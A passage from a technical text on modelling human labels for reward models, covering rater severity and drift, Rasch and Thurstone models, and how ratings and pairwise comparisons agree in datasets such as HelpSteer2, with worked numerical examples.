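Suppose summary G has a true quality of 4 and summary H a true quality of 3. A strict rater with an offset of −1 gives G a 3, and a lenient rater with an offset of +1 gives H a 4. Subtracting these scores makes H look one point better, when it is actually one point worse. Either rater would have ranked the two correctly by comparing them directly, since the strict rater would score them 3 and 2, and the lenient rater 5 and 4. Subtracting scores across raters reverses the order whenever the worse item's rater is more lenient than the better item's rater by more than the true gap in quality.

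In the general model, one person who judges both at the same time perceives a difference of

$$(a_r q_G + b_{rt} + \varepsilon_G) - (a_r q_H + b_{rt} + \varepsilon_H) = a_r(q_G - q_H) + (\varepsilon_G - \varepsilon_H).$$

A rater's offset cancels when they compare two items, however large it is and however far it has drifted. The choice also has no top category, so the saturation seen on the rating form disappears. The stretch remains, but as long as it is positive it can't reverse the order by itself and only changes how often noise reverses it. In Thurstone's Case V, the stretch multiplies the gap between the items. With a gap of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1 on each item, a rater with a stretch of 1 prefers G 76% of the time, and one with a stretch of 0.5 prefers it 64% of the time.

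Subtracting two ratings that one person gave in the same sitting also cancels the offset, apart from rounding and saturation. If one person rates every answer to a prompt, the offset therefore doesn't affect the order of the answers. But it adds the same amount to every rating for that prompt, exactly like the free constant $c(x)$ in a model trained on comparisons. The level, which was the reason for collecting ratings, then depends on who rated the prompt.

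A comparison keeps anything that affects the two items differently. Annotators may favour the answer on the left, or the one they read last. They may also click at random. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, model carelessness with

$$P(A \succ B \mid \text{worker } s) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(q_A - q_B)\big),$$

where $\beta_s$ is 1 for a good worker, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for one who reliably picks the worse answer. They estimate $\beta_s$ and the qualities together from the comparisons, without a set of known answers. They also describe an earlier model in which a worker sometimes decides by irrelevant features such as screen position.

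Differences in taste also affect comparisons. The strict interview reviewer was much stricter about slow replies than about structure, so if they compared a slow, well-organised interview with a quick, muddled one, that strictness would count against only the slow one. Sometimes there is no single right answer. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, point out that an ideal translation in one dialect may be wrong in another.

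### Standardising each rater's scores

The usual repair is to subtract each rater's mean and divide by that rater's standard deviation:

$$z_{ir} = \frac{y_{ir} - \bar y_r}{s_r}.$$

Standardising each rater's scores removes the offset and the stretch if all raters saw equally good items with an equal spread. Otherwise it also removes real differences in quality. Suppose one rater sees answers of quality 4 and 5, another sees answers of quality 1 and 2, and both score them perfectly. After standardising, each rater has one answer at −1 and one at +1, so the answer of quality 2 outranks the answer of quality 4.

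Assigning items at random prevents this only on average. With $n$ items per rater, subtracting the mean removes the variance of the offsets but adds the variance of item quality divided by $n$. Using the figures from the anaesthesiology exam and ignoring rating noise, the two are equal when

$$n = \frac{1.13^2}{0.42^2} \approx 7.$$

So subtracting a rater's mean would do more good than harm only if the rater had scored more than about seven items. Peer reviewers often score fewer. John Langford, a program chair of the 2012 machine learning conference ICML, reported that normalising reviewers' scores there was "significantly harmful".

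The mix of items can matter even in large evaluations. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, used simulations based on real data to show that a few very good or very bad systems can change the ranking in a translation competition. Giving every annotator the same proportion of outputs from each system helps, but it doesn't correct for drift, because each annotator still has a single mean for the whole period.

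### Shared anchor items

If everyone rates some of the same items, differences on those items show the offsets without any assumption about the other items. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) used a shared set of 1,000 pairs, each containing a machine translation into English and an English reference. Evaluators for every language could judge these pairs, so their scores could be used to compare the strictness of, say, people who score translations from Thai and people who score translations from Finnish. Adjusting scores this way assumes that people are as strict when they compare two English sentences as when they compare a translation with a foreign original. That may be false, since the strict interview reviewer's severity varied so much from one criterion to another.

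Ratings of anchor items are noisy too. If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, an offset estimated from four anchor items has a standard error of 0.5, and adjusting for that offset adds the same error to all the rater's other scores.

Correcting for drift requires repeating the anchors over time. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models. For each one, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the drift from the model's results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so not all the drift was common to every model. But if users now need better answers, correcting the labels back to the 2023 standard would discard information a developer wants.

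### Many-facet Rasch models

Exam boards often estimate everything at once with a many-facet Rasch model, which treats ratings as ordered categories and gives each rater a severity. The version in Uto (2022), *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, implies that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = 1.7\,\big(q_i - \beta_{rt} - d_{rk}\big).$$

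Here $\beta_{rt}$ is rater $r$'s severity at time $t$, in effect the offset with its sign reversed, and $d_{rk}$ is how hard that rater makes the step from $k-1$ to $k$. If a rater is one unit stricter, their odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are lower by a factor of $e^{1.7}$, about 5.5. Separate steps for each rater can describe someone who avoids the ends of the scale, and a reward model can also learn cut points of this kind. For drift, Uto assumes that each severity is normally distributed around the previous one, with a spread estimated for each rater, so the model can follow a gradual change without treating each session as unrelated to the last.

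The model can separate severe raters from poor items only if the data link the different groups of raters and items. Suppose one set of raters scores only the items in group X and another set scores only those in group Y. Adding 1 to the quality of every item in Y and to the severity of every rater who scored them leaves each $q_i - \beta_{rt}$, and therefore every probability, unchanged. More ratings within each group cannot distinguish the original values from the shifted ones.

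Good designs include planned overlap between raters. In the British physicians' exam that McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006) analysed in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, two examiners watched every candidate on each of seven tasks. Researchers have not settled how much overlap is enough. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that accuracy depends heavily on the number of raters and tasks in common. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* quotes guidance that as little as 7% linking data is enough, but calls the evidence for it very sparse. In one simulation, three shared performances per examiner worked almost as well as eight. In another, the estimates got steadily worse as the number of shared performances fell.

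A simpler model with constant severity would not quite fit the interview data. The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they both scored, more than sampling noise would explain. Even a model with drifting severities can't separate all raters becoming stricter together from the items getting worse, unless raters repeatedly score some of the same items.

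### Can scores still beat rankings?

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores from different people can be useful for more than each person's ranking of the items. Many researchers conclude that only the rankings are useful, because these repairs are fragile.

In Wang and Shah's basic setting, there are two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item, assigned at random. Reviewer $j$ reports $f_j(x)$ for an item of value $x$, where an adversary may choose $f_j$ to be any strictly increasing function. Neither reviewer sees both items, so a method based on rankings can only toss a coin. Always choosing the item with the higher score can also be right only half the time, because if one reviewer's scores are all above the other's, this rule picks whichever item the lenient reviewer got. Wang and Shah show that no deterministic rule is guaranteed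 to do better than a coin toss.

A randomised rule is. Choose the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2},$$

where $w$ is any strictly increasing function from 0 up to 1, such as $w(x) = x/(1+x)$. The bigger the gap in scores, the more the rule trusts it.

The strict and lenient raters show why this works. If the strict one rates G and the lenient one rates H, the scores are 3 and 4. With a gap of 1 in H's favor, the rule wrongly chooses H with probability 0.75, so it is right 25% of the time. If the raters swap, G gets 5 and H gets 2. With a gap of 3 in G's favor, the rule is right 87.5% of the time. Each assignment is equally likely, so the overall success rate is 56.25%.

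The proof is the same argument in general. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the scores that the two reviewers would give the truly better item, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the scores they would give the other one. Each reviewer would score the better item higher, so $u_1 > v_1$ and $u_2 > v_2$, and therefore

$$(u_1 - v_2) + (u_2 - v_1) > 0.$$

Each bracket is the better item's lead under one of the two possible assignments. Their sum is positive, so if one assignment gives the worse item the higher score, the other gives the better item the higher score by a larger margin. A rule that gives more weight to larger margins must therefore do better than chance. Wang and Shah extend the result to noisy scores, to many reviewers per item and to ranking many items when every true order is equally likely.

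The guarantee does not set a minimum size for the advantage. With offsets of −10 and +10 instead of −1 and +1, the success rate drops to 50.1%. When raters are well calibrated, the rule does worse than choosing the higher score, because it sometimes picks the item with the lower one. In Wang and Shah's simulation of that case, the rule made only about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss, while choosing the higher score made none. The guarantee also requires the functions to strictly increase, which a five-point scale violates. If both reviewers would give both items a 5, the rule does no better than a coin toss.

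The theorem is also narrow. In the two-item setting, it shows that scores beat having no rankings at all, not that they beat the judgment of someone who has looked at both items. Wang and Shah had peer review and careful laboratory tests in mind. They exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings and where rankings are often faster to collect. Much of the labelling for reward models is closer to these crowdsourced tasks.

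## Datasets with both labels, and how far the labels agree

A joint model assumes that an answer's ratings and comparison results come from the same latent quality. Testing this assumption requires data in which people both rated and compared the same answers. The best-known example is from NVIDIA, which released ratings as HelpSteer2 in 2024 and comparisons of the same answers as HelpSteer2-Preference a few months later.

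### How annotators labelled HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,681 prompts, most of them from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Each prompt has two answers from different sources, usually two language models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness.

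Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that someone who found one answer much better would also give it a much higher helpfulness score. The ratings are therefore already partly comparative.

The same annotators then chose among the six graded preferences, which did not include a tie. The instructions that Wang and colleagues reproduce define the strength of a preference largely by the kind of fault. An answer is "much better" if it is correct and the other isn't. "Slightly better" is only for answers that are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well. Annotators who could find no difference had to prefer the shorter answer. Some still wrote in their justifications that the two answers were equal.

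Wang and colleagues coded the preferences from −3 to 3 and cleaned them in three steps:

1. For each pair, they kept the three most similar labels and rounded their average to a whole number.
2. They dropped the pair if those three labels spanned more than 2 points, which removed 10% of pairs. With labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points.
3. They dropped pairs with a rounded average of 0. These were 22% of the remaining 9,125, which left 7,118.

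Agreement was measured with weighted Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size.

| Labels | Stage | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Raw | 0.489 |
| Preference | After steps 1 and 2 | 0.843 |
| Preference | After step 3 | 0.878 |
| Helpfulness rating | Initial collection | 0.465 |
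| Helpfulness rating | After clearer guidance and quality checks | 0.706 |
| Helpfulness rating | After final filtering | 0.791 |

The figure of 0.878 is for the cleaned dataset, and it is high largely because the cleaning removed disagreement. Step 2 removes no pairs with five labels, because at least three of the five must fall on the same side of the scale, and labels on one side differ by at most 2 points. By comparison, three labels chosen at random would pass 28% of the time. HelpSteer2 had 3.41 annotators per answer on average, so if every answer had either three or five, about a fifth had five, and those were the answers people had disagreed about most.

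The raw figure of 0.489 better reflects how well two annotators agree on a preference. The vendor and the researchers also filtered the ratings heavily, together discarding about half of all annotations.

### How the two labels relate

Across the 9,125 pairs, the overall preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by one point in 58.0% of pairs with a slight preference, and by three or four points in 93.4% of pairs with a strong preference.

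The labels disagree mostly about ties. About 27% of pairs had equal ratings, and 45.5% of those still had a consistent preference. Another 7.4% of all pairs had no overall preference although their ratings differed by a point or more. In total, one label gives a tie and the other gives a winner in roughly a fifth of all pairs.

Wang and colleagues take the 45.5% as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than a five-point scale. That is probably part of the explanation, but the rule about shorter answers would also produce consistent preferences between answers whose quality nobody could tell apart. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn to favor shorter answers because of the instruction sheet.

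Annotators also slightly favoured the second answer, which won 41.6% of pairs against 36.5% for the first. Most of the gap came from slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators favour whatever they read last. The second answer also got the higher rating more often (39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% where it was rated lower), so the act of choosing did not create the bias. Either explanation could still be right, because people also rated the answers in sequence. Showing each pair in both orders would have shown which was right.

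The correlation of 0.90 is harder to interpret because the same person gave both labels in one sitting. An annotator who has just given A a 4 and B a 2 is unlikely to prefer B, if only to avoid looking careless. And an annotator who misreads A will make the same mistake in both labels.

The joint likelihood also treats the errors in the two labels as independent once the qualities are known. Suppose one person's rating difference and preference each measure the gap between two answers with an error variance of 1, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of the two measurements then has error variance

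$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

If the two labels are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the average of the two has 0.5 times the error variance of one label. With an error correlation of 0.8, it has 0.9 times the variance. The two labels together then give only as much information as about 1.1 independent labels, but the model treats them as two independent labels and becomes too confident.

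### When different people give the two labels

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons from different people. They generated answers with Alpaca-7B, a small and now very dated language model, and recruited 26 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated single answers from 1 to 7. The other thirteen saw pairs and chose one answer or "equal", an option the form asked them to use sparingly. Four workers rated each answer and four compared each pair, for 500 pairs in all. GPT-3.5 did both tasks on 42,000 pairs.

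Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked whether they matched the direct comparisons. The two differed for 59.4% of the pairs labeled by humans and 58.0% of those labeled by GPT-3.5. The table splits these figures by type of mismatch and adds the match rate expected if the two kinds of label were unrelated but each kept its own share of ties and wins.

| Result | Humans | GPT-3.5 |
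|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie on one label, winner on the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Same result expected by chance | 33.0% | 38.3% |

In most disagreements, one label is a tie and the other is a preference for one response. Opposite preferences are much rarer, but agreement is still only a little above chance.

Many of the ties are by-products of the method. Human raters gave a large share of answers a perfect 7, and two answers rated 7 tie however much they differ. GPT-3.5 had no tie option when it compared answers. Bansal and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its choice changed, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. Those ties reflect its sensitivity to position as much as any judgement that two answers are equal.

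The 59.4% should also be compared with how often people disagree when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues report that one worker's comparison agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a choice as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons agree 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1% of the time. So the two kinds of label agreed about as well as people who were all making comparisons. Averaging over several people on both sides should have raised the agreement between label types, which makes the match a little less reassuring. Still, much of the "inconsistency problem" in the paper is ordinary disagreement between annotators.

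The reversals were also more common on pairs with closer ratings. The human ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when the ratings and comparisons gave the same winner, and by 1.28 when they gave opposite winners.

### Does the label type change which model wins?

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, both reward models picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and judges compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

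When people compared answers side by side, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by the model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and those picked by the model trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated the answers singly, the gains over a random answer were 5 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons. The paper describes this as each method winning under its own kind of evaluation, but the 0.7-point gap in the second evaluation is far too small to support that, since each win rate has a standard error of up to 2 points. The 5.9-point lead of the model trained on comparisons is more interesting, because it disappeared when people rated the answers singly.

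A repeat with smaller reward models and GPT-3.5 as judge showed a clearer crossover. The picks of the model trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge rated answers, but lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. The pattern remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the loss function was not the cause. However, in these repeats GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the verdicts. If it has different quirks when it rates than when it compares, each reward model would learn the quirks of its own label type and do better when the judge used the same format.

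### Newer evidence

No later study repeats this design on a large scale, but several supply missing pieces.

People often contradict themselves even on a single kind of label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of answers and repeat 75 of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" label. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, ratings and comparisons gave the same winner in 66% of the pairs where both gave one. The tasks differ and 75 comparisons is a small sample, but it would be unreasonable to expect two label types to agree much more often than one person agrees with themselves.

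*EuroExec* (2026) compares how much judgements vary between people and between formats. Evaluators ranked language models' work on business decisions, scored it against a rubric and filled in a checklist. The three judgements from a single evaluator agreed better than judgements from different evaluators. Between evaluators, the correlation was only 0.29 for rubric scores and 0.52 for checklists. This suggests that the choice of evaluator affects judgements more than the format does, though remembering what they had just written on the previous form may have made evaluators more consistent with themselves.

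In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the aesthetic quality of items shown singly or in pairs. Rankings from pairs were closer to the group's consensus than rankings from ratings, with correlations for individual experts of 0.777 to 0.923 for pairs and 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. These are rank correlations, so an expert's overall strictness or leniency would not lower them. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of scores at either end of the scale from 10% to 81%. They also differed in their comparisons, where one expert never declared a tie and another declared one for a quarter of pairs.

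People can also use the scale for graded preferences differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs labeled with the same six options as before. The labels clustered around "better" for one response or the other on general, science and coding prompts, but around zero on multilingual prompts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the multilingual prompts may have trained its annotators differently from the vendor for the other three groups, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference came from the same vendor as the other three groups and still clustered around zero, while the coding prompts came from the same older collection and their labels did not. "Better" may therefore represent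 different gaps in quality in two parts of one dataset.

### Other datasets with both labels

HelpSteer3-Preference has matching absolute labels in the form of written feedback. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to comment on the same answers. Each comment had to begin by calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, which amounts to a five-point rating. Annotators could look at both answers before finalising their comments, so these ratings are partly comparative. The preference dataset drops any pair that at least one annotator marked as having no valid answer, which removes some of the clearest information about absolute quality.

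In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used only 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, but collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 graded preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over 25 people has a standard error of only 0.2, so these data are well suited to testing whether the two labels measure the same thing. Jiang and colleagues instead used them to compare reward models with people.

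In the table, "derived" means that nobody compared the answers and that developers computed the pairs from ratings.

| Dataset | Who labelled | Ratings | Comparisons and ties | Same person for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 with HelpSteer2-Preference | About 1,000 paid annotators | Five attributes, 0 to 4 | Six strengths, no tie; averages can round to 0 | Yes, ratings first |
| HelpSteer3 with HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 paid annotators, including specialists | Helpfulness, five levels in words | Six strengths, no tie; averages can round to 0 | Yes, ratings first |
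| Infinity-Chat | 25 people per item | Quality, 1 to 5 | Strong or weak preference, ties allowed | Main text doesn't say |
| *Peering Through Preferences* | 26 crowdworkers; GPT-3.5 | Quality, 1 to 7 | One answer or "equal" | No for people, yes for GPT-3.5 |
| *EuroExec* | Expert evaluators | Rubric scores and checklists | Rankings | Yes |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Helpfulness, creativity, humour and others, five points | Rankings of replies | Not necessarily |
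| HelpSteer (2023) | About 200 paid annotators | Five attributes, 0 to 4 | Derived | No comparisons |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four attributes | Derived | No comparisons |

The pairs in the best-known version of UltraFeedback are derived from its ratings, so the dataset doesn't have two separate labels. GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. As Wang and colleagues describe, other developers then averaged each answer's ratings on four attributes and paired the top answer with a random one of the other three. Adding those pairs to the ratings in a joint likelihood would count the same information twice and make the two labels look almost perfectly consistent.

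### Judging alone or side by side

Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge one item alone, from joint evaluation, in which they see the alternatives together. Preferences can reverse between the two. In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee described to people two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition and the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one, but when each person saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary would pay more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number is hard to judge without another to compare it with, whereas a torn cover looks bad on its own.

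The same should apply to answers from language models. A rater can tell from a single answer that it ignores the requested format, but is more likely to miss an omission. In the earlier example about the blue sky, a rater who sees only answer B may never notice that it leaves out what happens to the other colours, but a rater who also sees answer A will.

Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their labels, and in one of their examples, workers focused on different things when rating than when comparing. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on its length and wording. One response was a short question without a blank, and the other was a rambling story that broke nearly every rule. Raters went through the rules and gave the question a 4 and the story a 2. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the story, and one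 of them called the question "kind of boring".

This example is hard to generalise from. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare, yet here the raters gave the dense answer a lower rating and the people who compared preferred it. Different workers also did the rating and the comparing, so some of the contrast may just be a difference in taste.

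In a more direct test, Bansal and colleagues kept the same 1 to 7 rating scale and changed only whether people saw one answer or two together. The winner or tie implied by the ratings differed between the two setups for 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as between ratings and comparisons. So seeing two answers together may matter more than whether people respond with a number or a choice. However, the researchers don't report how often the implied result would change if people rated single answers twice, and with labels this noisy that figure could also be high.

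Older survey research suggests a modest difference between ratings and rankings. According to Wang and colleagues, Alwin and Krosnick found in 1985 that the two gave similar overall results for people's values but captured different aspects of them. In 2000, McCarty and Shrum found that forced rankings separated the items more clearly.

When the formats conflict, either one can be the better guide. Most chatbot users see one answer, as a rater does when giving an absolute score. If they would never notice an omission, a comparison gives it more weight than it has in use. But if the omission matters even when unnoticed, as with a missing warning about a drug dose, the comparison is the more useful label.

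### One latent quality or two?

Ratings and comparisons can disagree somewhat even if both measure a single latent quality. Noise makes labels differ at random, and a coarse rating scale turns small differences in quality into ties. The correlation between two noisy measurements of one quantity is at most $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities (the share of each measurement's variance that is not noise).

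For HelpSteer2, weighted κ can serve as a rough estimate of the reliability of one person's label. The average of three labels then has reliability

$$R = \frac{3\kappa}{1 + 2\kappa},$$

which gives 0.94 for preferences and 0.92 for helpfulness ratings. The highest correlation to expect is therefore about 0.93, and the observed value is 0.90. Differences between two ratings are probably less reliable than the ratings themselves, which would lower the limit further. On these figures there is little room for a second quality. But shared errors also raise the observed correlation, so HelpSteer2 can't rule one out.

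The human labels from Bansal and colleagues avoid shared errors and give a similar result, with ratings and comparisons agreeing about as well as different people doing the same task. Their evaluation results, however, suggest that part of the difference between the labels is systematic, at least for GPT-3.5. The reward model trained on ratings won when the judge rated responses but lost when the judge compared them. Random noise would not explain this reversal, because it would make a model better or worse under both kinds of evaluation.

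Ratings and comparisons could differ systematically if people weigh the same features differently in the two tasks. Suppose answer J scores 4 for accuracy and 2 for liveliness, while answer K scores 3 and 4. Raters who give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and liveliness 0.2 put J ahead, at 3.6 against 3.2. People who compare the answers and weigh both features equally put K ahead, at 3.5 against 3.0. Even with no noise in either label, a model that gives each answer a single quality score cannot fit both.

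A joint model would fit a compromise between the two kinds of judgement, and that compromise would depend on how many labels of each kind the developer collected. More labels would reduce the model's uncertainty about the compromise without making it a better description of either judgement.

Differences in taste cause a related problem. When annotators split evenly between two answers, a model with one quality score per answer rates the answers as equal. Jiang and colleagues found pairs on which people spread almost evenly over all the options, including strong preferences in both directions. Averaging those labels gives a tie, even though the annotators include two groups who want different things.

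Before fitting a joint model, a developer can test whether ratings and comparisons measure the same quality. One group rates a sample of answers one at a time, a separate group compares the same answers, and each group repeats some of its judgements. If ratings and comparisons disagree with each other no more than repeated labels of one type do, treating them as measures of a single quality is a reasonable simplification. If they disagree more, even after averaging over many people, the developer needs to model two correlated qualities and decide which one to train the language model to improve.

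## A joint Thurstone model with continuous ratings

If ratings and comparisons measure one quality, a developer can estimate it from both at once, using a formula for the probability of each kind of label. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, combine Thurstone's Case V for comparisons with a normal distribution for ratings on a continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100. (A form with only a few categories needs thresholds on the latent scale instead.) The researchers wanted to merge studies of image quality, in which the same picture might get a 4 out of 5 from one laboratory and a 2 from another.

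### The comparison half

Suppose people compare items $i$ and $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times and choose $i$ in $w_{ij}$ of them. Case V gives $i$ the same chance of winning each time, so the number of wins follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(w_{ij} \mid q_i, q_j) = \binom{n_{ij}}{w_{ij}}\, p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}} (1-p_{ij})^{\,n_{ij}-w_{ij}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right).$$

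Multiplying this over all the pairs that anyone compared gives the likelihood of the comparisons.

The noise $s$ sets the unit of the scale. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use the unit introduced earlier, in which 75% of people choose the better of two items that are 1 unit apart, so $s$ is $1.4826/\sqrt{2} = 1.0484$. With this $s$, 63% of people choose the better item when the gap is 0.5, 91% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 3.

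They call the unit a just-objectionable difference, to distinguish it from the older just-noticeable difference. If a blurred photograph and a grainy one are equally far from the original in quality, the gap between them is 0, even if they look plainly different. Similarly, two answers with equal scores may be very different, because equal scores mean only that people comparing the two choose each half the time.

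### The rating half

Let $y_{ir}$ be the rating that rater $r$ gives item $i$. The model assumes that a straight line converts ratings into latent quality:

$$a\,y_{ir} + b = q_i + \varepsilon_{ir}.$$

The slope $a$ is the number of quality units in one rating point, and $b$ shifts the result up or down. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = -8$, for example, a rating of 80 converts to 0 and a rating of 60 to −2. The noise $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is normal with standard deviation $acs$, where the noise ratio $c$ allows ratings to be more or less noisy than comparisons. The probability density of a single rating is then

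$$P(y_{ir} \mid q_i) = \frac{1}{cs\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a\,y_{ir}+b-q_i)^2}{2a^2c^2s^2}\right).$$

In the published version, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe $c$ as the ratio of the two noises, but a rating's noise on the latent scale is $acs$, so $c$ is that ratio only when $a = 1$. In their video study, one unit of quality was worth roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale. If the ratings were left on that scale, the reported $c$ of 1.5 would mean a rating noise of 1.6 points, and people's ratings are much noisier than that. The reported values presumably apply after the ratings are converted to latent units.

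They also print $1/(acs)$ in front of the exponential, but the correct factor for a density in $y_{ir}$ is $1/(cs)$. With the extra $1/a$, the likelihood grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero and all the qualities converge. The published scales did not collapse this way, but those from a new implementation could.

### Putting the halves together

The estimate is the set of values that maximises

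$$P(\text{comparisons} \mid q) \times P(\text{ratings} \mid q, a, b, c) \times P(q)$$

over all the qualities and over $a$, $b$ and $c$. An item that nobody rated, or a pair that nobody compared, simply contributes no factor.

Comparisons and ratings together determine the slope $a$. If people choose one item over another 75% of the time and the two items' ratings differ by 7 points, then 7 points correspond to 1 unit and $a$ is about 0.14. Ratings alone could not determine $a$, because they don't measure how many points correspond to a 75% preference.

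The zero point is still arbitrary, since adding 5 to every quality and to $b$ changes no probability. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fix the undamaged original image at 0, so most other scores are negative. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) uses the same unit but gives the reference a score of 10, and uses that shared value to align groups of videos that nobody compared with each other. Language model answers rarely have a flawless original to use as a reference. A developer could instead set zero at the quality corresponding to a chosen rating, such as 3 out of 5, which amounts to fixing $b$.

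The last factor, $P(q)$, is a Gaussian prior centered on the average quality, with a spread that grows with the number of items. It handles unanimous pairs. If all eight people choose the same item, the comparison likelihood keeps rising as the quality gap grows, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that such pairs stretched the whole scale, and that removing them shrank it too much. Their prior, which was on the distances between items, reduced the error.

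### A worked example

This example uses $a = 1$ and $c = 1.24$, the value of $c$ that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found for a large image dataset. Eight people compare two answers, L and M, and six choose L. Four ratings of each answer average 4.2 for L and 2.2 for M.

The comparisons imply a gap of

$$1.4826 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 1.4826 \times 0.6745 = 1.00.$$

The uncertainty in the gap comes from the variance of the observed share, which is $0.75 \times 0.25 / 8 = 0.0234$. Near a gap of 1, L's expected share rises by 0.214 per unit of gap, so the variance of the gap is about $0.0234 / 0.214^2 = 0.51$.

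The ratings give a gap of $4.2 - 2.2 = 2$. A single rating has a noise standard deviation of $1.24 \times 1.0484 = 1.30$, so its variance is 1.69. The mean of four ratings has a variance of $1.69 / 4 = 0.4225$, and the difference between two such means has twice that variance, 0.845.

Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives

$$\frac{1/0.51 \times 1 + 1/0.845 \times 2}{1/0.51 + 1/0.845} = \frac{1.96 \times 1 + 1.18 \times 2}{1.96 + 1.18} \approx 1.4.$$

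The comparisons get 62% of the weight. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.56, compared with 0.71 for the comparisons alone and 0.92 for the ratings alone. Inverse-variance weighting is a good approximation here, since maximising the two likelihoods together, without the prior, gives 1.39.

The noise ratio $c$ determines how much the ratings affect the joint estimate, which would be 1.6 with $c = 0.8$ and 1.2 with $c = 2$. Like a prior, the ratings also keep the estimate finite when the comparisons are unanimous. If all eight people had chosen L, the estimated gap would be infinite from the comparisons alone, but about 2.5 with the ratings included.

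### What the ratings add across prompts

In the earlier example with two answers about the blue sky and two about paracetamol, comparisons within each prompt did not determine the constant offset between the two prompts' rewards. Ratings determine it because the same $a$ and $b$ apply to every answer.

However, all the information about that constant then comes from the ratings. With one rating per answer and the noise above, the average level of each two-answer prompt has a standard error of $1.30/\sqrt{2} = 0.92$, and the difference between the two prompts has a standard error of 1.30. Even a thousand more comparisons within the prompts would not reduce the uncertainty in that difference, because they only add information about the gaps between answers to the same prompt. But they would reduce the standard error for a single answer from 1.30 towards 0.92.

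### Evidence from video and images

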